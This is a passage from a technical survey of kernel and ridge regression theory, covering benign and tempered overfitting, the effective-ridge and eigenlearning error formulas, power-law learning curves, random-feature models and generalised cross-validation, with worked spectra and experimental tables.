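| e^(−i) | infinite | infinite | Catastrophic |

The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), and the tangent kernel of ReLU networks have α = (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional inputs, so their predicted limit is (1 + 1/d)σ². In ten dimensions this is 1.1σ², which is hard to distinguish from benign overfitting. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, so its overfitting is catastrophic. Adding any fixed positive number to the diagonal of K makes all of these kernels benign. In the scaling used here, a ridge parameter that shrinks like 1/n is enough.

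The limits are derived by treating the kernel's eigenfunctions as Gaussian, an approximation that doesn't always give the right constants. In one dimension, for example, the Laplace kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. At a new input a fraction u of the way between two points, the prediction has noise variance (u² + (1 − u)²)σ², which averages (2/3)σ². The test error is therefore (5/3)σ², whereas the formula gives 2σ², although it still predicts the correct type.

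Mallinar, Simon and colleagues also trained large neural networks (ResNets) to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels. With more data, the test error levelled off above zero, and the level rose with the share of flipped labels. In their classification experiments, this relationship approached a line of slope one, so flipping 10% of the labels would lead to a test error of about 10%. When they stopped training early in a similar test on photographs of house-number digits, the networks came close to benign behaviour.

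In a single training run on a constant target plus noise, a smaller network predicted almost perfectly at first, but its test error began to rise when its training error fell below the noise variance.

These data sets are small by current standards, and nobody can observe the limit of infinite data directly. Still, the results are evidence against benign overfitting as a general description of deep networks. Interpolation may look harmless on standard benchmarks partly because few of their labels are wrong.

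### The cost of overfitting for any target

A high test error can come from fitting noise or from a target that the model couldn't have learned anyway. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by dividing the test error of the interpolating model by that of ridge regression with the best possible ridge parameter. They proved that, for any target function and any k below n with R_k above n, this ratio is at most

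(1 − k/n)⁻² × (1 − n/R_k)⁻¹

The two-level spectrum gives 1.37. A second version of their bound, which uses r_k instead of R_k, gives 1.23.

The argument starts from an approximate formula for test error, set out in the next section, which is a product of two factors. The first is at least 1 and depends on the spectrum, n and λ but not on the target. The second is σ² plus the part of the signal that the model misses, and it is smallest when λ is zero. No ridge parameter can therefore bring the error below the second factor's value at λ = 0, and the interpolating model's error is that value multiplied by the first factor. When each eigenvalue is a quarter of the one before, the first factor at λ = 0 is about 1.4n, or 139 for 100 examples.

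High-dimensional inputs can produce a favourable spectrum without anyone designing it. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, a kernel that depends only on the inner product typically has 101 large eigenvalues for constant and linear functions, then 5,049 smaller, equal ones for quadratic functions. With 1,000 examples, the bound is about 1.54. The test error can peak again near 5,000 examples, where there are about as many examples as quadratic directions.

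### Narrow conditions

For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many eigenvalues, benign overfitting is rare. Bartlett and colleagues proved that eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) (log(i + 1))^(−β) are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Slower decay makes the total variance infinite, and faster power-law decay leaves too few directions of comparable variance. Even in the benign case, the excess error falls only as 1/log n, so increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a million halves it.

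The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n. Adding a little independent noise to every direction then makes even a rapidly decaying spectrum benign, provided the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The two-level spectrum is an example.

Benign overfitting is also fragile. Setting 900 of the thousand small eigenvalues to zero changes the covariance by at most 0.001 in any direction, a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. But only 110 directions then remain for 100 examples, and the excess error from noise rises from about 0.2σ² to about 10σ². Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, prove that such changes can matter even when they become vanishingly small relative to the covariance, and give an example in which the excess error goes from zero to 0.17σ².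 Adding a few enormous eigenvalues, by contrast, has little effect on the variance. It is therefore risky to judge whether overfitting is benign from an estimated covariance that looks close to the true one.

Test inputs from a different distribution can also undo the benefit. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, show that each direction's contribution to the variance is proportional to its eigenvalue in the test data. If the small eigenvalues of the two-level spectrum were ten times larger in the test data, the tail term would rise from 0.1 to 1. In their experiments with real images, adding noise to the test images made the interpolating model perform worse, while blurring them made it perform better.

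### Low variance with high bias

The sum k/n + n/R_k concerns only the noise. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) treats bias as a separate way for interpolation to fail when the signal lies in an unfavourable direction. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) explains that the model doesn't estimate the signal's tail components, so their whole contribution becomes error.

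In the two-level example, suppose the target has variance 1 and depends only on the first direction. The model shrinks the weight on that direction by 1%, giving an error of about 0.0001. If the target has the same variance but depends on one of the thousand small directions instead, it requires a weight of about 32. The model recovers only about 9% of that weight, because some 90 examples' worth of fitting capacity is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Its error is about 1, no better than always predicting zero. The variance bound is 0.2σ² in both cases.

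The same problem arises when the eigenvalues are equal. In the earlier table, 1,000 features gave a low excess error because the labels were pure noise. If the labels had contained a signal, the minimum-norm solution would have kept only about a tenth of it on average.

Bartlett and colleagues are cautious about applying these results to neural networks. Their proof requires features that are linear combinations of independent components, and the gradient features of a wide network don't have this form.

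### Other norms

Gradient descent started from zero finds the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other optimisers favour other norms. In some settings Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, selects the solution whose largest weight is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that benign overfitting can occur for every ℓ_q norm with q above 1, including this one. (The ℓ_q norm is the qth root of the sum of the absolute weights raised to the power q.)

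The spectrum needed depends on the norm. With m small eigenvalues of size s, the condition for the Euclidean norm is that sm be far below n and m far above n. The two-level example satisfies this, since sm is 1, m is 1,000 and n is 100. The largest-weight norm requires sm² to be far below n, and the example fails this because sm² is 1,000. Under that norm, using the tail directions adds so little to the norm that the solution can start fitting the signal with them as well.

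*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, October 2026) extended the theory to less restrictive assumptions about the data, for all finite q above 1. Its conditions require, among other things, that little of the signal lie in the tail, and for q = 2 they match the best known ones. For q between 1 and 2, the conditions allow eigenvalues to decay no faster than about i^(−2(q−1)/q). The limiting decay exponent is 1 for the Euclidean norm and 2/3 for q = 1.5, so under them norms that favour sparse weights need flatter spectra and more features. These conditions are sufficient, but a spectrum that violates them might still be benign.

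For q = 1, earlier work had proved benign overfitting with Gaussian features, but Barzilai and Shamir show that the excess error can grow like σ² log n when each feature is a random sign times a constant. The covariance matrix can be the same in both cases, so for this norm the spectrum alone doesn't determine whether overfitting is benign.

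## How the spectrum and the sample size fix what a kernel learns, from 2020

The tail effective ranks bound the error from noise only up to constant factors, and they do not account for the target function. A sharper formula predicts the average test error of kernel ridge regression from the population eigenvalues, the target, the noise variance and n. Sollich derived it in 2001 for Gaussian processes, and Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan connected it to wide neural networks in 2020. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) later derived it using little more than linear algebra in *The Eigenlearning Framework*.

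### The effective ridge

Let e_i be the kernel's ith eigenfunction, scaled so that its average square over all inputs is 1, and let s_i be its population eigenvalue. Let u_i be the vector of e_i's values at the n training inputs. The kernel matrix is the sum of s_i u_i u_iᵀ over all i.

Suppose the target is e_i itself, without noise, so the labels are u_i. The prediction is a mixture of eigenfunctions, and the ridge formula gives the coefficient of e_i in it as

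s_i u_iᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹u_i

This is the fraction of direction i that the model has learned. Three steps turn it into something computable:

1. Split K + nλI into s_i u_i u_iᵀ and a remainder M. The standard formula for inverting such a sum turns the fraction into s_i/(s_i + 1/q), where q = u_iᵀM⁻¹u_i.
2. Treat the entries of u_i as independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to M. For large n, q is then close to the trace of M⁻¹. Removing one direction out of many barely changes this trace, so 1/q is nearly the same for every i. Call it κ.
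3. Add up the fractions. Their sum is the trace of K(K + nλI)⁻¹, which equals n minus nλ times the trace of (K + nλI)⁻¹, or n − nλ/κ.

The result is an equation for κ:

sum of s/(s + κ) over the population eigenvalues + nλ/κ = n

Simon and colleagues set the ridge parameter to zero first and restore it at the end, which gives the same equation. The left-hand side falls as κ rises, so the equation has only one solution. If λ is zero and fewer than n eigenvalues are nonzero, κ is zero.

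κ is the effective ridge. On average, a model trained on n examples shrinks each direction as ridge regression with parameter κ would if it knew the population covariance exactly. Writing d for the effective dimension at κ, the equation becomes

κ = λ/(1 − d/n)

so κ is always larger than λ when λ is positive. For the five-eigenvalue spectrum (16, 4, 1, 0.25, 0.0625) with λ = 1, κ is 1.03 with 100 examples and 1.30 with ten.

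Only the second step is an approximation, and it is a bold one because the actual eigenfunctions all depend on the same input, so their values can't be independent. Atanasov and colleagues call the assumption Gaussian universality and review the work supporting it when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The Laplace kernel in one dimension is an exception, as the previous section showed. Simon and colleagues justify the assumption mainly by experiment, and say that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why it works so well on realistic data.

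*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) cites three papers from 2024 that give versions of these formulas for finite samples instead of only in the limit: one by Cheng and Montanari, one by Misiakiewicz and Saeed, and one by Defilippis and colleagues.

### A fixed total of learning

Simon and colleagues call the learned fraction the direction's learnability. For any target with average square 1, they define learnability as the product of the target and the prediction, averaged over inputs and training sets.

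Under their conservation law, the learnabilities of any complete set of mutually orthogonal functions add up to exactly n when λ is zero, and to less than n otherwise. This part needs no Gaussian assumption and holds for every training set with an invertible kernel matrix, because the sum is the trace in the third step above.

That trace is also the classical degrees of freedom, which equal n for every interpolating model. By the conservation law, these n units are divided among the possible targets, and the kernel's eigenvalues determine how. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase the learnability of its own eigenfunction and decrease that of the others, so no kernel is good for all targets.

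Simon and colleagues illustrated the law with ten points on a circle. They used each of a kernel's ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target and added up the ten learnabilities. The total was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks trained in the ordinary way.

The law also gives a quick proof that some problems are hard. In one example, each input has d values, each +1 or −1, and the target depends on whether the number of +1s is odd. For odd d and any rotation-invariant kernel, which includes the tangent kernel of a fully connected network, this target has the lowest learnability among 2^(d−1) eigenfunctions. Since the learnabilities sum to at most n, the target's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1) and its test error at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With d = 21 and 100,000 examples, the error is at least about 0.82, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

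Plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue s, the learned fraction L = s/(s + κ) is an S-shaped curve that crosses one half at s = κ. More data moves the curve towards smaller eigenvalues without changing its shape. An additional example raises each L in proportion to L(1 − L), so it helps most with directions that are about half learned. The same curve gives the probability that a state is occupied in a gas of n non-interacting fermions, and Simon and colleagues used this analogy to find an explicit approximation for κ.

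### The error formula

The average prediction contains a fraction L_i of the target's component along direction i. If that component has size v_i, a squared error of (1 − L_i)²v_i² remains.

Predictions also vary between training sets. Simon and colleagues find that the learned coefficient of direction i has variance E·L_i²/n, where E is the expected test error, including the noise σ² in the test labels. In ordinary least squares with plenty of data, the variance would be σ²/n. Here E replaces σ² because the unlearned parts of the target disturb the estimates as noise does.

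Let df₂ be the sum of the squared learned fractions. The variances then add up to E·df₂/n, so

E = unlearned signal + σ² + E·df₂/n

Solving for E gives

E = (sum of (1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²) / (1 − df₂/n)

The numerator depends on the target, but the multiplier 1/(1 − df₂/n) depends only on the spectrum, n and λ. It amplifies both the unlearned signal and the noise. Any part of the target in a direction with eigenvalue zero has L = 0, so it counts as noise. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) note in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* that this can make the test error rise with more data even when the labels contain no noise.

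The two-level spectrum of the previous section has ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001. Without a ridge, the equation for κ is

10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = n

With 100 examples, κ is about 0.0101. The model learns 99% of each large direction and 9% of each small one, so df₂ = 10 × 0.99² + 1,000 × 0.09² ≈ 17.9. The multiplier is 1.22, and the excess error from noise is 0.22σ².

The tail effective ranks gave 0.2σ². That estimate in effect assumes that the model learns all of each large direction and 10% of each small one, which would make df₂ equal to 20. It also leaves out the amplification, and these two errors nearly cancel.

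Other sample sizes give very different results:

| Examples | κ | Learned, each large direction | Learned, each small direction | df₂ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 73% | 0.3% | 5.3 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 0.048 | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 99% | 9% | 17.9 | 1.22 |
| 300 | 0.0024 | 99.8% | 29% | 94 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 100% | 99% | 990 | 101 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,010 | 2.02 |

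The multiplier has a low peak near ten examples, the number of large directions, and a very high one near 1,010, the total number of directions. It is large when the model has learned about n directions almost completely and the rest hardly at all, because df₂ is then close to n. Spreading the same n units of learning thinly over many directions keeps it small. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) uses κ and a normalised df₂ to explain the same peak in kernels computed with quantum circuits.

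The numerator always falls as n grows, because κ falls and every learned fraction rises. More data can therefore be harmful only through the multiplier, which a ridge penalty limits. With 1,000 examples, a penalty of λ = 0.001 gives κ = 0.0016 and lowers the multiplier from 101 to 1.18. The small directions are then 38% learned instead of 99%, while the large directions are still 99.8% learned.

Simon and colleagues found a second way that more data can increase the error, which doesn't depend on the number of directions. For a target along a small direction, the error can rise from the first example. Without a ridge, this happens if the direction's eigenvalue is less than half the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the sum of the eigenvalues. That threshold is 0.45 for the two-level spectrum. For a noiseless target along one of its small directions, the formula gives an error of 1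 with no data, 2.1 with ten examples and 1.01 with 100. The error rises at first because the model fits the examples with a function in the large directions.

Simon and colleagues compared the formulas with kernel regression and with networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The tasks included artificial eigenfunctions and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions were close throughout, and in one experiment they remained good for networks only 20 units wide. These were small problems, and a later section covers tests on the features of larger networks.

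### Alignment with the target

The eigenvalues alone don't determine the test error, because the numerator also depends on the target. In the two-level example of the previous section, the model learned a target along a large-eigenvalue direction almost perfectly and one along a small-eigenvalue direction hardly at all, although df₂ is the same for both.

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a target aligns with the kernel by its cumulative power, which is the share of the target's variance that lies along the first i eigenfunctions. They show that, for the same spectrum and relative noise, a target with a higher share than another at every i has a lower error relative to its total variance at every sample size.

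They tested this on real images with the tangent kernel of a two-layer network, using two tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two sets of images, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s, and the theoretical curves matched both results. The error fell faster because the cumulative power rises faster for 0s and 1s. A Gaussian kernel also had similar eigenvalues on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but very different cumulative power.

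Every measure that uses only the eigenvalues has a serious limitation, because it ignores how well the target aligns with the leading eigenfunctions. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) points this out for the effective dimension and for the index k in the theory of benign overfitting. If training reorders the eigenfunctions so that the target moves to the leading ones, but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, the model predicts better and neither measure changes.

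Alignment also affects how much regularisation helps. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) finds that a ridge penalty tends to increase the error for most targets, except those along the trailing eigenvectors. The two-level example behaves similarly with 100 examples, a target of variance 1 and no label noise. Setting λ = 0.01 raises the error from 0.00012 to 0.00051 for a target along a large direction. For a target along a small direction, the best ridge is so heavy that the predictions are close to zero, and it lowers the error from 1.01 to 1.

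### Power-law learning curves

When both the spectrum and the target follow power laws, so does the test error. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) assume eigenvalues i^(−α) and a target whose variance along direction i is proportional to i^(−1−2αr). Here r measures alignment, and a larger r means that more of the target lies in the leading directions.

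Without a ridge or noise, κ is proportional to n^(−α), and the model learns roughly the first n directions. With α = 2 and n = 100, for example, direction 64 is half learned. The target's variance beyond direction n is proportional to n^(−2αr), and the test error falls at that rate when r is at most 1. When r exceeds 1, that variance is negligible compared with the error from slightly shrinking the leading directions, which is proportional to κ², or n^(−2α). The test error is therefore proportional to n^(−2α·min(r, 1)).

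Noise changes this. Without a ridge, df₂/n tends to 1 − 1/α for a power-law spectrum, so the multiplier tends to α. The excess error levels off at (α − 1)σ², which is the tempered overfitting of the previous section. A ridge parameter that shrinks at the right speed removes the plateau, but the error then falls only as

n^(−2αm/(1 + 2αm)), where m is the smaller of r and 1

This is the rate of Caponnetto and De Vito, with 2m in place of their c.

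Researchers had reported both exponents for kernel regression but disagreed about why they differed, and some attributed the difference to typical versus worst-case data. Cui and colleagues showed that the faster rate applies when the noise is too small to matter at the given sample size, and the slower rate applies otherwise. With α = 2 and r = 1/2, the error falls as n^(−2) at first and eventually as n^(−2/3), even with the best ridge. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the fast rate lasts until about 100 examples and the slow one sets in by about 10,000 (ignoring constants), but with small enough noise, seeing the slow rate would take more data than anyone would ever collect.

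They estimated α and r for several real data sets and derived the exponents from them:

| Data and kernel | α | r | Exponent without noise | Exponent with noise, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd digit, polynomial kernel | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, even or odd digit, Gaussian kernel | 1.65 | 0.097 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or coat, polynomial kernel | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
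| Critical temperature of superconductors, Gaussian kernel | 2.7 | 0.046 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

An exponent of 0.36 means that ten times as much data divides the error by 2.3. The measured learning curves agreed well with these predictions, which is a success because Cui and colleagues didn't fit the exponents to the curves. They added artificial noise to the labels, and without a ridge the predicted plateau appeared on both image data sets. The evidence for the slower exponent is weaker because the values in the last two columns are so close. On the superconductor data they couldn't tell which rate applied, and on Fashion-MNIST with the best ridge they saw only the faster one. Their derivation also takes the number of features to infinity before the number of examples, a step they don't fully justify.

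Most of this work assumes a power-law kernel spectrum, but Rizzi and colleagues derive the spectrum from the inputs. They study polynomial inner-product kernels on D-dimensional Gaussian inputs whose variance in the j-th direction falls as j^(−a). When a = 0, all input directions have the same variance, and the kernel's eigenvalues form large groups, one for each polynomial degree, with equal eigenvalues within each group. The error then falls in steps as the number of examples grows, because the model needs on the order of D examples to learn the linear part of the target, D² for the quadratic part, and so on.

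When a is between 0 and 1 and the target is strongly aligned with the main input directions, the model can learn the target's degree-m part from about D^(m(1−a)) examples. With D = 1,000 and a = 0.5, the quadratic part takes on the order of a thousand examples instead of a million. The variance still peaks near D and D² examples, but the peaks become lower as a grows. The model can therefore learn the quadratic part with far fewer examples than it takes to reach the peak near D².

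When a exceeds 1, the kernel's eigenvalues fall with the same exponent as the input variances, apart from logarithmic factors. If a target decays fast enough, the model then learns it at the classical power-law rate, but it learns other targets abruptly. The smooth power laws of kernel theory therefore require strongly uneven input variances, at least for this family of kernels.

### Random features and finite width

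A model with p random features only approximates a kernel, and the approximation acts as a further ridge. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, kept the training data fixed and averaged over random draws of Gaussian features. They proved that the average prediction is close to that of kernel ridge regression with a larger ridge parameter κ, given by

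sum of s/(s + κ) over the eigenvalues of K/n + pλ/κ = p

This is the earlier equation with p in place of n and the sample spectrum in place of the population spectrum. The theorem requires no assumption about how the training data were generated. On 100 images of the digits 7 and 9, the average prediction and the matching kernel method had virtually identical test errors.

The sum is the effective dimension at κ. This equation implies that it can't exceed the number of features, p. It also can't exceed the number of examples, n, because K has only n eigenvalues.

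Atanasov and colleagues treat each kind of sampling as noise that multiplies the ridge parameter. With random training data as well as random features, the two factors combine:

κ = λ/((1 − d/n)(1 − d/p))

where d is again the effective dimension at κ, now over the population spectrum. As λ shrinks to zero, d rises to the smaller of n and p.

The double descent peak occurs where the two limits meet. Jacot and colleagues show that the variance between draws of the features depends on how fast the effective ridge changes with λ. When λ is near zero and there are more features (p) than examples (n), that rate is p/(p − n). With 100 examples, the rate is 11 for 110 features and 1.1 for 1,000, and it grows without bound as p approaches n.

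The average predictor over random draws of the features has no such peak. With at least as many features as examples and no ridge, it is exactly the kernel method's interpolating solution, so all the additional error of a single random feature model comes from the random draw of its features. Averaging many models removes this error, and a small ridge reduces it.

El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues describe the same effect through the spectrum in *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*. They let every hidden layer of a random network become infinitely wide except the last, which has width N. The spectrum of the resulting kernel matrix is that of the infinite-width kernel, distorted by Marchenko–Pastur noise with ratio n/N. Test error follows double descent as this distortion changes and approaches the infinite-width value as the distortion disappears. Their theorem requires only mild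 conditions on the activation function and the data, but it assumes that the random features stay fixed during training.

Width also affects power laws. Atanasov and colleagues use a distinction by Bahri and colleagues between two kinds of scaling when p and n differ greatly. Increasing the smaller one lowers the error at a rate that depends on the spectrum and the target. Increasing the larger one only brings the error closer to the limit set by the smaller one, and the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the larger one.

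A model with far more features than examples can still be limited by the randomness of its features as well as by the amount of data. Atanasov and colleagues found a regime in which variance from the random features dominates the error even though p exceeds n. The error then falls more slowly with additional data than it would for the infinite-width kernel. In networks, this slowdown can begin long before the number of examples reaches the number of parameters, or even the width.

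### Training time

The formulas above describe a fully trained model, but they can also describe one that stops early, since stopping at time t acts much like a ridge parameter of 1/t. Simon and colleagues used this to explain the "deep bootstrap", which Nakkiran and colleagues observed in 2020. In their experiments, a network's test error after a given number of steps hardly depended on the size of the training set, unless the network had already fitted all its examples.

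Let κ₀ be the effective ridge when λ is zero. Early in training, when t is far below 1/κ₀, more data makes no difference because κ is close to 1/t for any number of examples. Training and test error are also nearly equal, because the training error is (λ/κ)² times the test error. Once t is far above 1/κ₀, κ stays at κ₀, and only more data can lower it. For eigenvalues i^(−2), the change comes at t ≈ 4,000 with 100 examples and t ≈ 400,000 with 1,000. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with kernel regression on MNIST. The two experiments gave similar curves, and for the kernel the change came at the predicted t.

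Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, follow training directly instead of using a ridge penalty in its place. They study gradient descent with random noise added to the weights at each step, and assume the eigenvalues fall as a power law. The model still learns directions with large eigenvalues first. But because the sample is finite, the directions affect one another, and the slowly learned ones delay the rest.

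The bias falls over time while the variance from the noise accumulates, so the test error reaches a minimum and then rises. In the notation used here, with decay exponent α and target weights of similar size in all directions, their approximations are

bias ∝ (nt)^(−(α − 1)/α), variance ∝ (noise strength) × n^(−(α − 1)/α) × t^(1/α)

The bias can't fall faster than this, and the delays make it fall more slowly. Both expressions contain the same power of n, so the best time to stop doesn't depend on the number of examples. It is inversely proportional to the noise strength. (Kramp and colleagues add up the loss over the examples. If training used the average loss instead, one unit of their time would be n units of t, and the best t would grow in proportion to n.)

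Simulations with 100 features confirmed the relation between noise and stopping time. The power laws held only approximately, even with 1,000 features, because a finite number of features adds a non-negligible correction. After unlimited training without noise, the theory gives the same error as the formula of Canatar and colleagues.

Like all the results in this section, these assume a fixed kernel. It is unclear how much this assumption affects the exponents. Kramp and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan on how feature learning may alter scaling laws, and a 2026 paper by Coppola, Helias and Ringel suggesting that the kernel limit may still capture how networks behave with large amounts of data.

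## Predicting test error from training data alone, from 2020

The error formula of the previous section needs the population eigenvalues, the target and the noise variance, which are all unknown for a real data set. A much older formula needs only the training error and the degrees of freedom:

estimated test error = training error / (1 − df/n)²

This is generalised cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba (1979) used in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions* to choose how much to smooth a curve fitted to noisy data.

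Generalised cross-validation simplifies leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits each example in turn, refits the model and predicts the omitted label. Ridge regression doesn't need the refits, because omitting example i, with nλ held fixed, changes its error from r_i to r_i/(1 − H_ii), where H_ii is the ith diagonal entry of the hat matrix. Generalised cross-validation replaces each H_ii with the average of these entries, df/n.

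When df/n is small, 1/(1 − df/n)² is close to 1 + 2df/n. Generalised cross-validation then adds about 2df/n times the training error, while Mallows's correction adds 2df/n times the noise variance σ². The two nearly agree for a good model with plenty of data, but only Mallows's correction requires σ².

They can differ a lot when there are many features. Take the two-level spectrum again (ten eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001), with 100 examples, λ = 0.01 and labels that are pure noise of variance 1. The fit has about 53.9 degrees of freedom and an average training error of 0.24. Generalised cross-validation gives

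0.24 / (1 − 0.539)² = 1.13

The previous section's formula also gives 1.13 for the error on new inputs. Mallows's correction instead estimates the error on new labels at the training inputs, which it correctly gives as 0.24 + 2 × 0.539 = 1.32. That error is higher because the fitted function has a spike at each training input.

### Why it works with more features than examples

Early analyses of generalised cross-validation also kept the inputs fixed, so they don't explain why it should give the error on new inputs. The explanation comes from random matrix theory. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, give a short version of the argument, which starts from a form of the Marchenko–Pastur law:

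λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹

Here Σ̂ is the empirical covariance, Σ the population covariance and κ the effective ridge (the larger penalty that a finite sample imposes). The rest takes three steps:

1. Subtract both sides from the identity and take traces. The degrees of freedom, computed from the sample at λ, come out about equal to the effective dimension d of the population at κ. The equation κ = λ/(1 − d/n) then gives κ ≈ λ/(1 − df/n), which anyone can compute.
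2. Let w be the true weights, without noise. The training error is λ² times wᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w, and that expression is the derivative of wᵀλ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w with respect to λ. By the law above, it is about dκ/dλ times wᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹w.
3. The test error is κ² times the same quantity, because dκ/dλ equals the multiplier 1/(1 − df₂/n) of the previous section.

The ratio of test error to training error is therefore κ²/λ², or 1/(1 − df/n)². The target affects both errors in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio.

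Wei and colleagues show that noise needs no separate treatment. They add a feature equal to the noise times a tiny number and give it a weight equal to the reciprocal of that number. As the number shrinks to zero, ridge regression on the extended features becomes ridge regression with noisy labels. With many features, a noisy linear problem is therefore indistinguishable from a noiseless one with a complicated target.

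### The limit of zero ridge

A model that interpolates has zero training error and n degrees of freedom, so the formula becomes 0/0. The limit is finite, though. The vector of training errors is λ(K/n + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix, and 1 − df/n is λ times the average eigenvalue of (K/n + λI)⁻¹. Both the numerator and the denominator of the formula contain λ², and cancelling it leaves

(1/n) yᵀ(K/n + λI)⁻²y / [(1/n) Tr (K/n + λI)⁻¹]²

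which is well defined at λ = 0 if K has an inverse.

Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues derived this estimator, which shares its name with their paper *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (2020), from the effective ridge. They showed that 1/κ is close to the average eigenvalue of (K/n + λI)⁻¹, and that the expected test error is about κ²/λ² times the expected training error. Substituting the first result into the second gives the estimator. They don't cite Craven and Wahba, but later papers, including *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), point out that the two estimators are the same.

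The estimate is high when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors of K/n with small eigenvalues, even if the training error is zero. Suppose there are two data points, K/n has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and the labels have components 3 and 1 along the corresponding eigenvectors. At λ = 0, the numerator is (9/16 + 1)/2 = 0.78, the denominator is ((1/4 + 1)/2)² = 0.39, and the estimate is 2.0. If the components are 1 and 3 instead, the estimate is 11.6. Predicting zero everywhere would have an error of about 5 in both cases. Two points are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the labels affect the estimate in the same way when there are many points.

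This also answers an objection in *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR*, which disputes the claim of Jacot and colleagues that training error can predict test error. Its reason is that any full-rank kernel matrix can fit any labels almost exactly once λ is small enough. This is true, but the estimator depends on how fast the training error vanishes as λ falls, and that speed differs between the two sets of labels in the example.

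Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator with three standard kernels on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from the Higgs particle physics data set. The estimator closely tracked the test error over a wide range of ridge parameters and kernel widths. With only 200 images, minimising either the estimator or the fourfold cross-validation error gave the settings with the lowest test error. Maximising the kernel likelihood, a common Bayesian criterion, gave too large a ridge. Cross-validation requires refitting the model for every candidate kernel and is hard to differentiate, whereas one can minimise the new estimator by gradient descent.

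The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. Jacot and colleagues assume Gaussian features and a positive ridge. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, reviews later proofs for models with more features than examples, some of which allow zero or negative ridge parameters, and extends them to targets that aren't exactly linear. In simulations with 100 examples and up to 4,000 features, ridge regression tuned by generalized cross-validation predicted about as well as with the best possible λ. But Shinkyu's theorem requires all population eigenvalues to lie between two positive constants, which excludes power-law spectra. Wei and colleagues allow such spectra, but their error bound is roughly proportional to 1/(λ√n), so it is uninformative when λ shrinks like 1/n, which they consider a natural choice.

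### A test on image networks

Wei and colleagues also ran the first large test on features from real networks. They used ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, either randomly initialised or pretrained on ImageNet. The features were the gradients of the output with respect to all the parameters, so the kernel was the network's own tangent kernel, not its infinite-width limit. They tested on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and Food-101.

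They first checked that regression on these features is a reasonable stand-in for a trained network. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the whole pretrained network on the new data.

| Pretrained network and data | Regression on final-layer activations | Regression on gradient features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
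| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

The gradient features come much closer to fine-tuning than the final-layer activations do, though a gap remains.

They then varied the number of examples and the ridge parameter, and compared three ways of predicting the squared test error from the training data. The first was generalised cross-validation. The second was a formula based on effective dimension, which uses only the eigenvalues and assumes the target is spread equally across all directions. They fitted its two constants, for signal and noise, to the observed test errors, which gave it an advantage over the other two. The third was the length of the weight vector divided by √n, which appears in many generalisation bounds.

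| Features | Correlation, cross-validation formula | Correlation, eigenvalues only | Correlation, weight length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
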